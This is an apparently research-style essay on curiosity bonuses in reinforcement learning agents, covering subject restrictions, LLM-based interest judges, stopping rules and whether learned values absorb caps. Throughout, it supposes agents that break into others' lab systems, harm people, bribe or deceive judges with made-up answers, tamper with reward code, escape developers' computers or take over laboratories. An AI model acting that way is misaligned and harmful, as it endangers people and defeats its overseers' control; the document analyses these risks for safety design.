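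Questions about the future are risky when the agent can affect the outcome. An agent could safely predict next year's eclipses, but not next year's election. If it is asked whether patients taking a drug will be alive next year, it can earn its bonus by predicting that they will die and then killing them. Designers can sometimes replace a risky question with a safer one about a lasting property, such as the drug's effect on a particular chemical reaction, which is the same whatever the agent does.

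Questions about what people will say are also risky, as the child's example shows. If the designated question is which alloy a panel of experts will judge better, an agent can settle it by persuading or bribing the panel.

For other questions about the future, Armstrong and colleagues propose a "counterfactual" method, which they say can make any process for learning a reward function uninfluenceable. One could apply the same idea to curiosity by asking whether the factory would have been open on Friday if nobody had switched the agent on. Burning the factory down would not change the answer. However, nobody can observe what would have happened in that case, so the agent would have to infer the answer from its model of the world, and its designers would find the answer hard to check.

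Rewarding an agent for answering a question can be dangerous even when the agent can't influence the answer, if the best way to find it is harmful. For example, an agent can't change the dose at which a chemical kills an adult human. It could learn something about that dose by experimenting on animals, but it would learn more, and so earn a larger bonus, by experimenting on people.

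## Restricting curiosity to a subject area

Designers who want an agent to research a field, such as the chemistry of solar cells, usually can't list every question worth asking. They could instead reward the agent for learning about the field as a whole. All the unknowns in the field then form one large designated question D, and the agent earns the targeted bonus I(D; O) for an observation O.

### Bonus, knowledge and action

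A subject restriction can limit which observations earn the curiosity bonus, what the agent may know about, or where it may act. Restricting only the bonus does not limit the agent's knowledge or actions.

A curiosity reward restricted to one subject can still give an agent a reason to study other things and break into systems it has no right to use. Suppose an agent is rewarded only for what it learns about solar-cell chemistry, and it runs one experiment a day, which earns 0.5 bits. A university has 100 equally good laboratories, and the agent could get into their control systems by spending a week studying the administrator who holds the passwords. It would earn nothing for what it learned about the administrator, and it would give up 3.5 bits of chemistry that week. But it would then earn 50 bits a day from the university's laboratories, which would make up the loss in less than two hours.

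Designers have to enforce restrictions on the agent's knowledge and its actions separately. Restricting its knowledge would require keeping information about people out of its training data and later observations. Designers might restrict its actions by confining it to its own laboratory without a network connection, much as BoMAI is confined to a sealed room.

Restricting a curiosity bonus also has no effect on exploration that happens without a bonus. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports that the activity of Eko, an already capable agent, could take a play-like form and produce reusable knowledge. Eko received no reward or curriculum indicating which activities were worth pursuing, and nobody prompted it to experiment or play.

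### Surprise about what the agent can affect

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) describes an early filter that was meant to stop agents from being distracted by things like leaves moving in a breeze. The paper distinguishes things an agent can control, things it can't control but that affect it (such as another driver's car), and things it can't control that don't affect it (such as the leaves). Curiosity was meant to cover only the first two groups.

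1. A neural network converts each image s into a list of 288 numbers, its features φ(s).
2. An *inverse model* looks at the features before and after an action and guesses what the action was. Training improves these guesses, so the features come to contain whatever helps to identify actions. The leaves don't help, so the network has no reason to represent them.
3. A *forward model* predicts the next features from the present ones and the action.
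4. The curiosity reward is the error of that prediction, r = (η/2) · ‖predicted φ(s′) − φ(s′)‖², where η sets the scale.

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a nine-room maze from the video game *Doom*, where the only reward besides curiosity was for finding a vest. Starting 270 steps away, a standard learning program without curiosity never found the vest, while the program with the module learned to find it every time. It still did so when white noise covered 40% of the image, but a version that predicted raw pixels struggled. Starting 350 steps away, the program with the module succeeded in 66% of runs and the other two never succeeded, though each program had only three runs.

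The filter fails when the agent controls the noise. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) added a television to a similar maze, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. This drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. This is probably because the action changes the screen, so features that identify the action have to include the screen, and the next channel is unpredictable. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) lists this as a known weakness of the method.

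The filter's more basic safety problem is that it directs curiosity towards things the agent can influence, which include its programmers' reactions but not distant stars. But designated questions are safest when the agent can't influence the answer.

The same experiments include a small example of a bonus encouraging behaviour it doesn't reward. An agent trained only on curiosity got through more than 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* It received no reward for dodging or killing enemies, but it learned to do both. Pathak and colleagues suggest it did so because an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game.

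### Innate attention

Byrnes thinks curiosity alone might not give a brain-like agent enough direction. The agent might spend eternity running Rule 110 in its head, or finding deeper and deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds, while ignoring everything about people and technology.

Rule 110 turns one row of 0s and 1s into the next. Each cell becomes 1 unless it and its two neighbours are 111, 100 or 000. Mathematicians have proved that this rule can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can, given a suitable starting row. An agent can therefore know the rule and still have no quick way to predict the row after a million steps.

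Byrnes suggests giving an agent an innate drive to attend to things such as human speech, human activities or technology. He points to evidence that the human brainstem directs newborns' attention towards faces and speech sounds. He thinks an agent might need this drive, like curiosity itself, only early in training.

However, an attention drive attracts the agent to a subject without excluding others. Suppose the bonus is five times the information gain for speech and equal to the information gain for everything else. The agent then prefers a speech recording that yields 0.3 bits, for a bonus of 1.5, to a cloud that yields one bit. Once it has learned so much about speech that a recording yields less than 0.2 bits, it goes back to the clouds. Designers could turn the drive into a restriction by giving no bonus for other subjects, but they would then need a reliable way to tell which subject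 an observation belongs to.

### Language models as judges of what is interesting

Designers can also leave the choice to a language model, which has learned from human writing what people tend to find worth doing. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to suggest goals. Its method, ELLM, repeats these steps.

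1. A program describes in words what the agent can see and what it is carrying.
2. The language model suggests goals, such as "chop tree".
3. The agent acts, and another program describes what it did.
4. A smaller language model measures how similar the description is to each suggestion. If the best match exceeds a threshold, the agent receives a reward equal to the similarity, but only once per goal in each episode.

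Du and colleagues tested ELLM in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game *Minecraft*. They expanded the agent's choices from 17 actions to 260, many of them nonsensical, such as drinking a furnace. Without being given the game's list of achievements, the agent learned to unlock about six per episode. An idealised version that rewarded exactly the sensible goals reached nine, and methods that rewarded only novelty stayed below three. In a second test, a simulated robot had to put misplaced household objects where they belonged. ELLM did better than the novelty methods in three of four rooms, and best in the two rooms where the language model was most accurate about where things belonged.

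*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to choose tasks rather than to reward discoveries. It starts from *learning progress*, the recent change in how often the agent succeeds at a task. This favours tasks that are neither mastered nor hopeless, but an agent can make progress forever on trivial variations, such as rearranging the silverware. OMNI therefore asks the language model which tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent can already do, and multiplies the weight of the others by 0.001.

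Their version of Crafter had 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones that only required larger quantities (such as collecting seven pieces of wood), and 1,023 that were impossible for the agent. If the agent made equal progress on all the feasible tasks, it would spend 90/105, or 86%, of its training on boring ones. With the language model's filter, it would spend 0.09/15.09, or 0.6%. The table gives the median number of tasks, over ten runs, on which the agent reached a success rate of at least 20%.

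| How the program chose tasks | Feasible tasks learned (of 105) | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and interest | 82 | 14 |

The agent learned more tasks in total even though it mostly ignored the boring ones, probably because an agent that can collect one piece of wood already has most of the skills it needs to collect seven. The language model's choices worked almost as well as a perfect list of the interesting tasks. But Zhang and colleagues chose which tasks counted as boring, and tasks that repeat another task with a different number are fairly easy to spot.

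OMNI's filter is also relative, because the program rescales the weights to add up to 1 after reducing them. If the agent stopped making progress on all the interesting tasks, the boring ones would receive nearly all of its training, even though their weights had been multiplied by 0.001.

Later work extends the idea to images and to new tasks. *SENSEI* (2025) has a model judge which of two images is more interesting, and trains a reward function on its judgments. The agent tries to reach interesting situations and then explores whatever it is uncertain about from there. In two environments, SENSEI collected more task reward than Plan2Explore, a leading method that seeks only uncertainty. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) has a language model write new tasks as code, then compares each one with the most similar tasks in a growing archive to check that it is different in an interesting way.

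The choice of language model used as a judge matters. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared 12 models' ratings of mathematics problems with people's ratings. Mistral models came closer to people's ratings of interest, while the other model families were better at judging difficulty.

None of these judges was designed to keep an agent away from dangerous subjects. In Crafter, for example, attacking a cow counts as a sensible goal, and ELLM's agents typically learned to do it.

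### Why the filter makes mistakes

In a brain-like agent, it is hard to hand-write a reward function that recognises a subject like chemistry. Byrnes illustrates this with mice, which run away when a dark shape expands in the upper part of their visual field, since it may be a bird. The circuit for this is innate, so it can't depend on the visual cortex, because the cortex learns from scratch and the genome can't specify which neurons will come to represent birds. The brainstem therefore has its own, cruder visual system.

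A designer who wants to reward only curiosity about chemistry doesn't know, when writing the reward function, where the trained agent's concept of chemistry will be, if it has one. Looking for the concept after training would help, but it might keep changing as the agent learned. The remaining options are to use crude cues, such as chemical formulas, or a separate model trained to recognise chemistry.

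Byrnes thinks a classifier that detects human speech with reasonable accuracy is trivial to build and would be good enough for an attention drive. Restricting curiosity takes more than reasonable accuracy, because a capable agent will look for the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a filter correctly classifies 99% of 10,000 possible activities, and one of its 100 mistakes is a strategy game with notation that resembles chemical formulas. An hour of the game yields five bits of information, and an hour of real chemistry yields 0.5. An agent that chose activities at random would spend one hour in 10,000 on the game, but an agent that maximises its bonus would play it constantly once it found it, at least until the game had little left to teach. The filter's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it will restrain such an agent.

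Du and colleagues found that actions that violate common sense, such as drinking a tree, made up 16.4% of the language model's suggestions but 32.4% of the goals for which the agent received a reward. With a prompt that contained more instructions but fewer examples, the figures were 20.5% and 54.8%. The share probably rose because these goals were easier to achieve than other mistaken suggestions, not because the agent sought them out. The agent could attempt a nonsensical action whenever the right object was in front of it, and the program counted the attempt as success. It could never achieve impossible goals, and it rarely achieved ones that didn't fit its situation.

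When Du and colleagues replaced exact descriptions of the agent's actions with those of a trained model, that model made mistakes too. The agent was often rewarded for things it hadn't done, especially when two achievements shared a word such as "wood" or "stone". It was never rewarded for chopping grass, because people had described this as collecting a sapling. Performance fell but remained fairly good. A filter that wrongly excludes something can also block everything that depends on it. The language model, for example, never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which the agent needs to mine stone.

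These experiments used language models that are now several years old, and Du and colleagues found that larger models made much better suggestions. Newer judges should make fewer mistakes, but more capable agents will also be better at finding the ones that remain. A SENSEI agent learns to predict the interest score of situations it has only imagined. This helps it explore, but a stronger planner could use these predictions to search for situations that the judge scores too highly.

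### Keeping people out of the agent's knowledge

An alternative to filtering the bonus is to try to prevent the agent from learning much about people. Kumar and Garrabrant wrote a post calling for more research on AI systems that contain no "human models", meaning models of what people want, approve of or do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, summarised the post in its *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019). Their examples of tasks that don't depend on people are theorem proving and manufacturing with atomic precision. A curious agent designed this way would learn only about subjects such as mathematics, science and engineering.

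One benefit would be that people could judge the agent's work more reliably. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine asking an AI to design a city's transit system and checking the design before building it. If the AI knows a lot about what people approve of, it may produce a design that looks good to them but isn't. Suppose half of the candidate designs are bad and the inspectors approve every good one. If they also approve 10% of the bad ones, an approved design is good with probability 0.5/0.55, or 91%. If the AI knows how to make 80% of the bad designs look good, the probability falls to 0.5/0.9, or 56%. An AI without human models could still fool the inspectors by accident, because developers may keep fixing and retesting it until its designs pass, but Kumar and Garrabrant expect this effect to be weaker.

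Kumar and Garrabrant also expect bugs to do less damage in an AI that doesn't model humans. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of an objective, an AI meant to solve puzzles will avoid solving them, while an AI meant to satisfy human preferences may do what people most dread. An AI with a good model of human psychology is also better equipped to hide its activities and manipulate people. If it cares about human values, others could manipulate it by threatening those values. A detailed simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system built to predict people might develop parts that pursue goals of their own, though they think human models increase this last risk only slightly.

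Restricting curiosity to a subject area has considerable drawbacks. Kumar and Garrabrant admit it isn't obvious how a superhuman theorem prover would lead to a better future. Instructions usually leave out things that people care about, and an AI that knows nothing about people can't infer them. Some work may require human-like thinking. Even abstract tasks reveal something about the people who set them, and designing a transit system requires considering its passengers.

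Other safety researchers have objected that the proposal gives up too much performance and that it rules out close human supervision of the AI's thinking, since such supervision would teach the AI about its supervisors. The second objection seems to me harder to answer, because supervision might catch problems that keeping the AI ignorant of people would not prevent. Kumar and Garrabrant don't regard their arguments as decisive.

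The proposal also conflicts with the best available filters for curiosity. ELLM and OMNI rely on language models that learned what people care about from human writing. Even if such a model stays outside the agent, every reward it gives the agent is evidence of what people find interesting. Byrnes's attention drive would deliberately direct the agent towards human speech. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training in virtual worlds, where an AI is less likely to develop models of humans than if it learns from human text and video. That would restrict knowledge far more effectively than withholding a bonus, because an agent with a curiosity bonus only for chemistry will still learn about people whenever this helps it do more chemistry.

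### A narrow subject can be endless

Even a perfect restriction on subject wouldn't limit how much an agent tries to learn. An agent restricted to mathematics would learn nothing about people, but it would always have more mathematics to explore. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) describes an agent with this restriction. The agent earns a reward for each new mathematical object it produces, equal to the object's interestingness score, and another program searches for the scoring formula that leads to the best long-run results.

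A much narrower subject can be just as bad. Suppose an agent is rewarded only for learning about Rule 110. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to fill 100 cells with 0s and 1s. For each of these starting rows, the agent can ask whether a certain cell will be 1 after a million steps. If it can't predict the answers and treats them as separate unknowns, each is worth one bit. At a billion answers per second, working through them all would take about 40 trillion years. A thousand times as many computers would cut that to 40 billion years, and the agent could then move on to rows of 101 cells.

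This agent has no interest in people, chemistry or clouds, so it has no reason to experiment on people. But it has as much reason to cover the Earth with computers as the agent that is curious about π, and it may want the space people occupy.

The ceiling on total information gain doesn't help here, because the agent's initial uncertainty about a subject like Rule 110 can be infinite. Curiosity does fade when a subject has little left to discover. When Pathak and colleagues gave their Mario agent further curiosity training on the third level, it got stuck at a difficult point and earned almost no reward. The average distance it covered then fell from 319 to 98, a decline they compare to boredom. But designers who want an agent to do open-ended research will tend to choose subjects with a lot left to discover. The stated aim of *OMNI* is for agents to keep learning new and interesting behaviours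 forever.

Designers can limit the scale by combining a subject restriction with a lifetime cap. With a 100-bit cap, the Rule 110 agent needs only 100 answers, which an ordinary computer can provide.

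## Curiosity that ends when the question is answered

Human curiosity often stops because the question has been answered, which is a better reason than reaching a cap. For example, a reader stops wondering who the murderer is after finding out. Designers could try to give an agent this kind of curiosity, which is about one question and ends when the agent learns the answer.

### How curiosity ends in people

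The psychologist Daniel Berlyne distinguished *specific* exploration, which aims at a particular piece of information, from *diversive* exploration, which relieves boredom. Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, illustrate specific exploration with monkeys that work on mechanical puzzles without a food reward, and diversive exploration with rats that prefer unfamiliar parts of a maze when they have nothing else to do. Only specific exploration has a natural end, because a bored rat has no question that a discovery could settle. Nagel (2023), in *Natural curiosity*, describes rhesus monkeys that worked eagerly on a device with six catches, clasps and levers until they could open it reliably.

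Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, explained curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that arises when people notice an *information gap* between what they know and what they want to know. In his theory, a small amount of information strengthens curiosity and enough information satisfies it, much as food does with hunger.

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2009), in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*, tested this theory on students at Caltech. In the first experiment, 19 students read 40 trivia questions in a brain scanner. For each question they silently guessed the answer, rated their curiosity from 1 to 7, stated their confidence in the guess and then saw the correct answer. If P is the confidence, from 0 to 1, the curve fitted to the ratings is

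curiosity = −0.49 − 0.39 · P + 4.77 · P(1 − P)

measured in standard deviations from each student's own average. A student with no idea of the answer was about half a standard deviation less curious than usual, one who was 50% sure was half a standard deviation more curious, and one who was certain was 0.9 less curious. In a later experiment, 30 students had to spend either a scarce token or some waiting time to see an answer, and they did so more often when they were more curious.

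Expected information gain doesn't follow this curve. Someone with no idea of an answer has the most to learn from it but isn't very curious. When a student's confidence rises from zero to 20%, there is usually less left to learn, yet the curve rises by about 0.7 standard deviations. An agent with human-like curiosity would therefore become more curious about a question as it made its first progress, and its designers couldn't tell from its initial indifference how hard it would later work on the question.

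The falling half of the curve shows that people who think they know an answer aren't curious about it, but not what happens when an answer arrives. Kang and colleagues found some indirect evidence on this in a second experiment, which measured the pupils of 16 students. When the students were very curious, their pupils began to widen one or two seconds before the answer appeared, were widest 0.8 seconds after it and were back to normal after about two seconds. Pupils respond to many kinds of arousal, so their return to normal doesn't prove that the students' curiosity had ended.

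In *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) reviewed the research on human and animal curiosity and found very little that directly tests whether curiosity ends when the question is answered. They single out one exception, a 2019 experiment by Wiggin and colleagues. All the participants saw a blurred picture, but only some of them then saw the sharp version. Those who didn't see it scored higher on a ten-item questionnaire about how curious they felt.

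Curiosity can also fade without an answer. Golman and colleagues gave people hard puzzles and offered the solutions to those who failed, either immediately or 24 hours later. Those who got the offer a day later were less willing to click repeatedly or do an unrelated task for a solution.

Curious people do not always want the answer as soon as possible. In an experiment reported in *Curiosity and the desire for agency*, 24 Columbia students could request the answer to a question whenever they wanted, and they waited longer when they were more curious. Perhaps they hoped to work it out for themselves.

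### Five properties of specific curiosity

Ady and colleagues argue that curious machines should have five properties of specific curiosity.

- *Directedness towards inostensible referents.* An inostensible concept is a known unknown, such as how a dark stain got onto a white wall. The agent plans a route to whatever would tell it.
- *Cessation when satisfied.* The motivation ends as soon as the agent has its answer, so curiosity doesn't draw it back to the page where it found the answer.
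- *Voluntary exposure.* The agent learns to seek out situations that make it curious, much as people buy detective novels.
- *Transience.* Curiosity also ends when something else takes up the agent's attention. A shopper may be intensely curious about a headline at the checkout and forget it on the way out.
- *Coherent long-term learning.* The agent prefers questions that connect with what it already knows, so it builds up knowledge in areas of lasting interest.

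Cessation and transience limit curiosity differently from a novelty bonus that decays with repeated visits. With a bonus of 1/√N for the Nth visit, an agent earns a total of 18.6 from its first 100 visits to a room. If it saw everything in the room on the first visit, which earned it 1, the other 17.6 rewards it only for coming back. An agent with specific curiosity would have no reason to return.

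One has to step on a floorboard three or four times to find out whether it squeaks, but a decaying bonus encourages repetition everywhere, including where a single look is enough. The bonus can also run out too early. An agent that has used it up at the edge of explored territory may leave without crossing into the unexplored part, and then has no incentive to come back. Ady and colleagues call such bonuses reactive because an agent can only receive them for something it has already observed, whereas specific curiosity is about something it has not yet observed.

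### A curious agent on a grid

Ady and colleagues built directedness, cessation and voluntary exposure into a small program. The agent moves around an 11 by 11 grid and can only move sideways, straight up or diagonally up. If it moves off the top, it reappears in the middle of the bottom row. The grid has no rewards. Its central square represents a bookshop and makes the agent curious on every visit.

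1. When the agent enters the central square, the program randomly picks one of nine squares near the top as the target, which stands for the answer.
2. The program computes a temporary value function, in which each step before the target counts as −1 and the discount factor is 0.9. A square one step from the target has a value of −1, a square two steps away −1.9, and the central square, four steps away, −3.44.
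3. The agent keeps moving to the neighbouring square with the highest temporary value, which takes it to the target by a shortest route.
4. On arrival, the program deletes the target and resets the temporary values to zero. The agent goes back to following its lasting value function, except that it picks a random move 20% of the time.

A shorter paper, *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* (Ady, Günther and colleagues, 2022), adapts the two value functions from Dyna-2. This game-playing method keeps one set of values for the current match and another for what holds in every match.

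The lasting value function V also changes while the agent is curious. When the agent moves from square x to square x′, the program applies the rule

V(x) ← V(x) + 0.01 · [0.9 · V(x′) − V(x) − T(x)]

where T(x) is the temporary value of x. Since T is negative on the way to a target, subtracting it raises V. The first trip adds 0.034 to the central square and 0.027, 0.019 and 0.010 to the three squares after it. It adds nothing to the target, because the agent's curiosity has ended by the time it moves on. When the agent later wanders into the centre from a neighbouring square, that square gains 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.034, or about 0.0003. In this way a trail leading to the centre grows by one square per visit.

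Over 30 runs of 5,000 steps, the central square developed the highest average value, while the values of the possible targets stayed close to zero. The agent also took increasingly direct routes to the centre.

Ady and colleagues then removed the properties one at a time.

| Property removed | Average number of targets reached | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Directedness | 1.2 | Circled on an arbitrary path and missed every target in nearly half of the runs |
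| Cessation when satisfied | 1 | Went straight to its first target and stayed there |
| Voluntary exposure | 54.2 | Went straight to each target, but found the centre only by chance |

The complete agent reached far more targets than any of these three. Without cessation, the agent spent 4,996 of its 5,000 steps revisiting an answer it already had. The design also worked when curiosity wasn't unpleasant. When Ady and colleagues replaced the penalty of −1 per step with a positive value for being at the target, and adjusted the rule for V to match, the agent behaved almost as before.

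The agent without directedness had no urge to look for the target, so its question usually stayed open. While it was open, each step added value to the square the agent was on, and the agent settled into a loop through those squares. If being curious is valuable in itself, an agent may do best by never answering its question. Ady and colleagues compare the looping to wireheading, in which an agent obtains its reward signal without doing what the signal was supposed to encourage.

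The conditions for this demonstration were very favourable. The programmers decided what would make the agent curious and where it would find the answer, gave it a perfect map, and left out any task that could compete with curiosity.

### An answered question and an unsatisfied drive

The most important finding for safety is that the agent learned a lasting preference for the square that gave it new questions, even though its curiosity about each question ended at the target. Satisfying an agent's curiosity about a question therefore doesn't satisfy its drive to find new ones. A full round from the centre to a target and back takes at least 11 steps, so an agent that has learned the way could get through more than 400 questions in a run.

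Ady and colleagues built this in deliberately and consider it a benefit. They compare the agent to a reader who finishes a novel and goes straight back to the bookshop for another. They also distinguish cessation from the feeling of having completely understood a topic, which may never come. Fastrich and Murayama found a similar pattern in people, who were more likely to be curious about a trivia question if they had been curious about the previous one, even if they had already received its answer.

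With this kind of curiosity, the agent with the passion for π could find each digit, lose interest in it and start wondering about the next, so it would want as many supercomputers as before. A more capable agent could also create new questions for itself, for example by mixing chemicals at random to see what happens.

One remedy is to leave out voluntary exposure. The agent without it reached an average of 54 targets per run, and its lasting values stayed at zero. Such an agent answers the questions it comes across but doesn't go looking for more, which may be what a cautious designer wants.

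However, the preference could return if the agent received an ordinary reward for each answer. If reaching the target gave a reward of 1 and the central square always led there in four steps, an ordinary value function with a discount factor of 0.9 would learn a value of 0.9³, or about 0.73, for the central square. To prevent this, the designer would also have to limit the supply of questions, for example to a fixed list.

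Even then, the preference may remain after the questions are answered. Ady and colleagues also tried a grid 101 squares wide without the automatic return to the middle of the bottom row. In one run, the agent visited the central square only twice because it got stuck in an area that had gained value while the agent was on its way to an earlier target. The area's value was falling, but so slowly that they didn't expect the agent to unlearn its preference in any reasonable time.

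A preference for curiosity may also take time to appear. In four experiments by Ruan and colleagues, most people chose not to be teased with missing information, even though they would then receive it. Ady and colleagues suggest that people come to like such situations through repeated experience, as with crosswords or detective novels. If the same is true of an agent, tests early in its training could miss the preference.

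### Deciding that a question is answered

On the grid, the agent has its answer when it reaches the right square. Real investigations have no such clear endpoint, so designers need a *stopping rule*, a test for whether the question has been answered that ends the curiosity reward for it once met. Ady and colleagues point out that people require more evidence for some questions than for others, and often take someone's word for the answer. The researchers don't expect the next curious machines to be as flexible.

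The simplest rule is to stop when the entropy of the agent's belief about the answer falls below a threshold. Suppose the agent is again asking which of two alloys conducts better, using a test that is right 90% of the time. With a threshold of 0.1 bits, it stops as soon as one alloy is two results ahead, because it is then 98.8% sure and has 0.095 bits of uncertainty left. If the test's errors are independent, the agent will stop at the wrong answer in one investigation out of 82, which is exactly the error rate its final belief implies.

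But the errors might all come from the one instrument in ten that is badly calibrated and always gives the wrong result. Repeating the test on the same instrument then reveals nothing new. The agent still stops after two results and is still 98.8% sure, but it is wrong one time in ten. Lowering the threshold to 0.001 bits only makes it collect five results from the same instrument instead of two. Once it has stopped, it has no curiosity reward to gain from discovering the mistake. Designers could require results from several instruments, although they would have to think of that in advance. (An agent that could edit its own beliefs would not need any instruments to get below the threshold.)

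A threshold also doesn't stop an agent from working on questions whose answers it can't obtain. Ady and colleagues give the example of where the nearest teapot orbiting the Earth is. In their design, an unreachable target would give every square the same temporary value of −10, the discounted sum of −1 per step forever, so the agent would wander at random. Each step would at first add 0.1 to the lasting value of the agent's current square, about three times what the central square gains from the first answerable question. Their experiments didn't include such a case, but by their formula an unanswerable question would create a stronger lasting preference than an answerable one.

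An agent could avoid getting stuck on hopeless questions by stopping when it makes no further progress. It would soon lose interest in white noise and, as Nagel notes, in a permanently dark room, because it would learn the room's pattern at once.

A lack of progress may be temporary. Suppose an agent is looking for a ball in one of 16 boxes and gives up after any observation that yields less than 0.1 bits. If the first box is empty, the agent gains only 0.09 bits and gives up, even though the ball must be in one of the other 15. It would do better to consider the expected gain from the next box, which is 0.35 bits. But looking one step ahead isn't enough if the question is whether the number of 1s among 100 unknown bits is odd, because only the last bit it checks reveals anything about the answer. The rule can also keep an agent going for too long. An agent that wrongly rules out that a coin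 is fair will keep changing its mind about which way the coin is biased, and may count every change as progress.

A time limit, unlike the other rules, ends work on every question regardless of what the agent believes. It would serve the same purpose as transience in people. Some reinforcement learning programs already abandon a goal that they haven't reached in a reasonable time. The designer has to trade off the risk of giving up too early against the time wasted on unanswerable questions. For example, if one question in ten is unanswerable and each of the others has a 1% chance of being solved on any given day, an agent with a 100-day limit would abandon 37% of the answerable questions. A 500-day limit would reduce that to less than 1%, but the agent would spend 500 days on every unanswerable question.

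Deadlines also give an agent a reason to take risks. If a careful method takes 120 days and a reckless one takes 50, an agent with 100 days can succeed only with the reckless one. A deadline also doesn't limit resources, since the agent could use a million computers for an afternoon. And if a slightly different question gets a new deadline, the agent can get more time by rewording the old question.

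Designers could instead leave the decision to an outside judge, such as a panel of experts or another program. A good judge might notice the faulty instrument, dismiss the question about the teapot, or reopen a question when new evidence appears. But the agent would then have an incentive to influence the judge.

Assume the agent earns 1 when the judge accepts its answer, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. Honest research takes 100 steps and always convinces the judge, so it is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Making up a plausible answer takes ten steps, and the judge accepts 20% of made-up answers. If the agent has only one attempt, making up an answer is worth 0.18, so the agent does the research. If it can try again after every rejection, making up answers until the judge accepts one is worth 0.65. With unlimited attempts, honest research is better only if the judge accepts fewer than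 about 6% of made-up answers. A more persuasive agent would need a stricter judge or fewer attempts.

The incentive is reversed if the agent earns reward for as long as the question stays open, because it then gains by keeping the judge unconvinced, perhaps by withholding its best evidence. Designers can weaken both incentives by giving the agent the targeted bonus as it learns and letting the judge decide only when the bonus ends, so that the verdict itself earns the agent nothing. Once the agent is 98.8% sure which alloy conducts better, it can expect to earn at most another 0.095 bits by delaying the verdict.

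## Whether the learner acquires the limit along with the drive

Caps, domain restrictions and stopping rules are written into the reward function, but the agent judges plans by its learned value function. A limit therefore affects its plans only if the agent has learned it from the rewards it received. Training may teach an agent to value learning without teaching it when to stop.

### How a limit gets into the value function

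Each reward changes the agent's value function. A simple rule for the value V of a concept, such as "finding something out", is

V ← V + α · (r − V)

where r is the reward that arrives when the agent has the concept in mind and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1 and a reward of 1 per bit, the value of a bit rises from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.19, and passes 0.9 after 22 bits. If the agent then reaches its cap and the reward stops, the same rule takes the value below 0.1 again after another 21 bits.

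To represent a limit on curiosity, an agent needs one value for learning before the cap and another for learning after it, so it needs some concept of having had enough. If it has only a single value for learning, it would lose the drive when the reward stops at the cap, without learning the limit. It would then have to learn to value learning again in its next training episode.

*Credit assignment* is the step that decides which concept a reward should change. It can pick the wrong concept. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes imagines that Tessa punches him but he mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa, and is then nervous around Jessa. An agent can assign credit only to concepts it already has, and early in training it has none. An agent that reaches its cap on its first day in a new laboratory might conclude that the laboratory is dull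 and look for a better one.

Byrnes's post *Reward Function Design* gives a human example of a conflict between the two functions. Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their innate reward function would assign the drug a very high reward if they tried it. Similarly, an agent could act on an interest that its reward function would no longer reward.

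### A cap that training never reaches

Suppose designers cap the curiosity reward at 10 bits per episode and train the agent in a small laboratory, where no episode yields more than 6 bits. The first three rows of the table show a training episode. The last two show what would happen if the same episode continued in a larger laboratory after training.

| Step | Information gain (bits) | Total so far | Reward with the cap | Reward without a cap |
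|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 14 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 20 | 34 | 0 | 20 |

The capped and uncapped rewards are equal on every training step. If the designers deleted the cap and repeated the training with the same random numbers, they would get the same agent, so the cap has had no effect on what the agent values.

More training of the same kind doesn't make the program more likely to learn the limit. If a learning program is initially nine times as likely to settle on "learning is good" as on "learning is good up to 10 bits", the odds are still nine to one after a million episodes, because every training reward is equally probable under both. What the agent ends up valuing depends on which idea is easier for the program to learn. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) expect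 programs to favour goals that are simpler than the intended one or that bring more frequent reward. "Learning is good" is simpler than the same rule with an exception.

Byrnes points out that the value function "reward is good" also fits any history of rewards. An agent with that value function would lose interest in learning once it reached the cap, as the designers intended, but it would also be interested in any other way of getting reward, including tampering with the code.

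An agent can fail to learn a domain restriction in the same way. If the reward covers only chemistry and all the training material is about chemistry, "learning about chemistry is good" and "learning is good" predict the same rewards. If the material covers only solar cells, "learning about solar cells is good" predicts them too, so the agent's curiosity could also end up more restricted than the designers wanted. Real training material would probably include a few facts outside chemistry, like the serial number on a sample's box. An agent could learn from these that serial numbers are not worth learning, but it might not conclude the same about human psychology.

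Stopping rules have a version of this problem. If every training episode ends as soon as the agent answers its question, the agent never experiences a step where further checking earns no reward.

An agent that keeps updating its value function after training will discover the cap the first time it passes 10 bits. But it makes this correction only after carrying out a plan, which Byrnes notes is too late for some plans, such as escaping from the developers' computers or editing the reward function. Suppose the agent expects to learn 1,000 bits by taking over a city's laboratories. If it hasn't learned the cap, it values the takeover at 1,000 and finds out that the reward is only 10 after it has taken them over.

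Greater intelligence doesn't solve this. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that if an agent plans with a biased estimate of reward, a better model of the world can worsen its behavior, because it pursues the wrong goal more competently.

### A cap that the agent cannot sense

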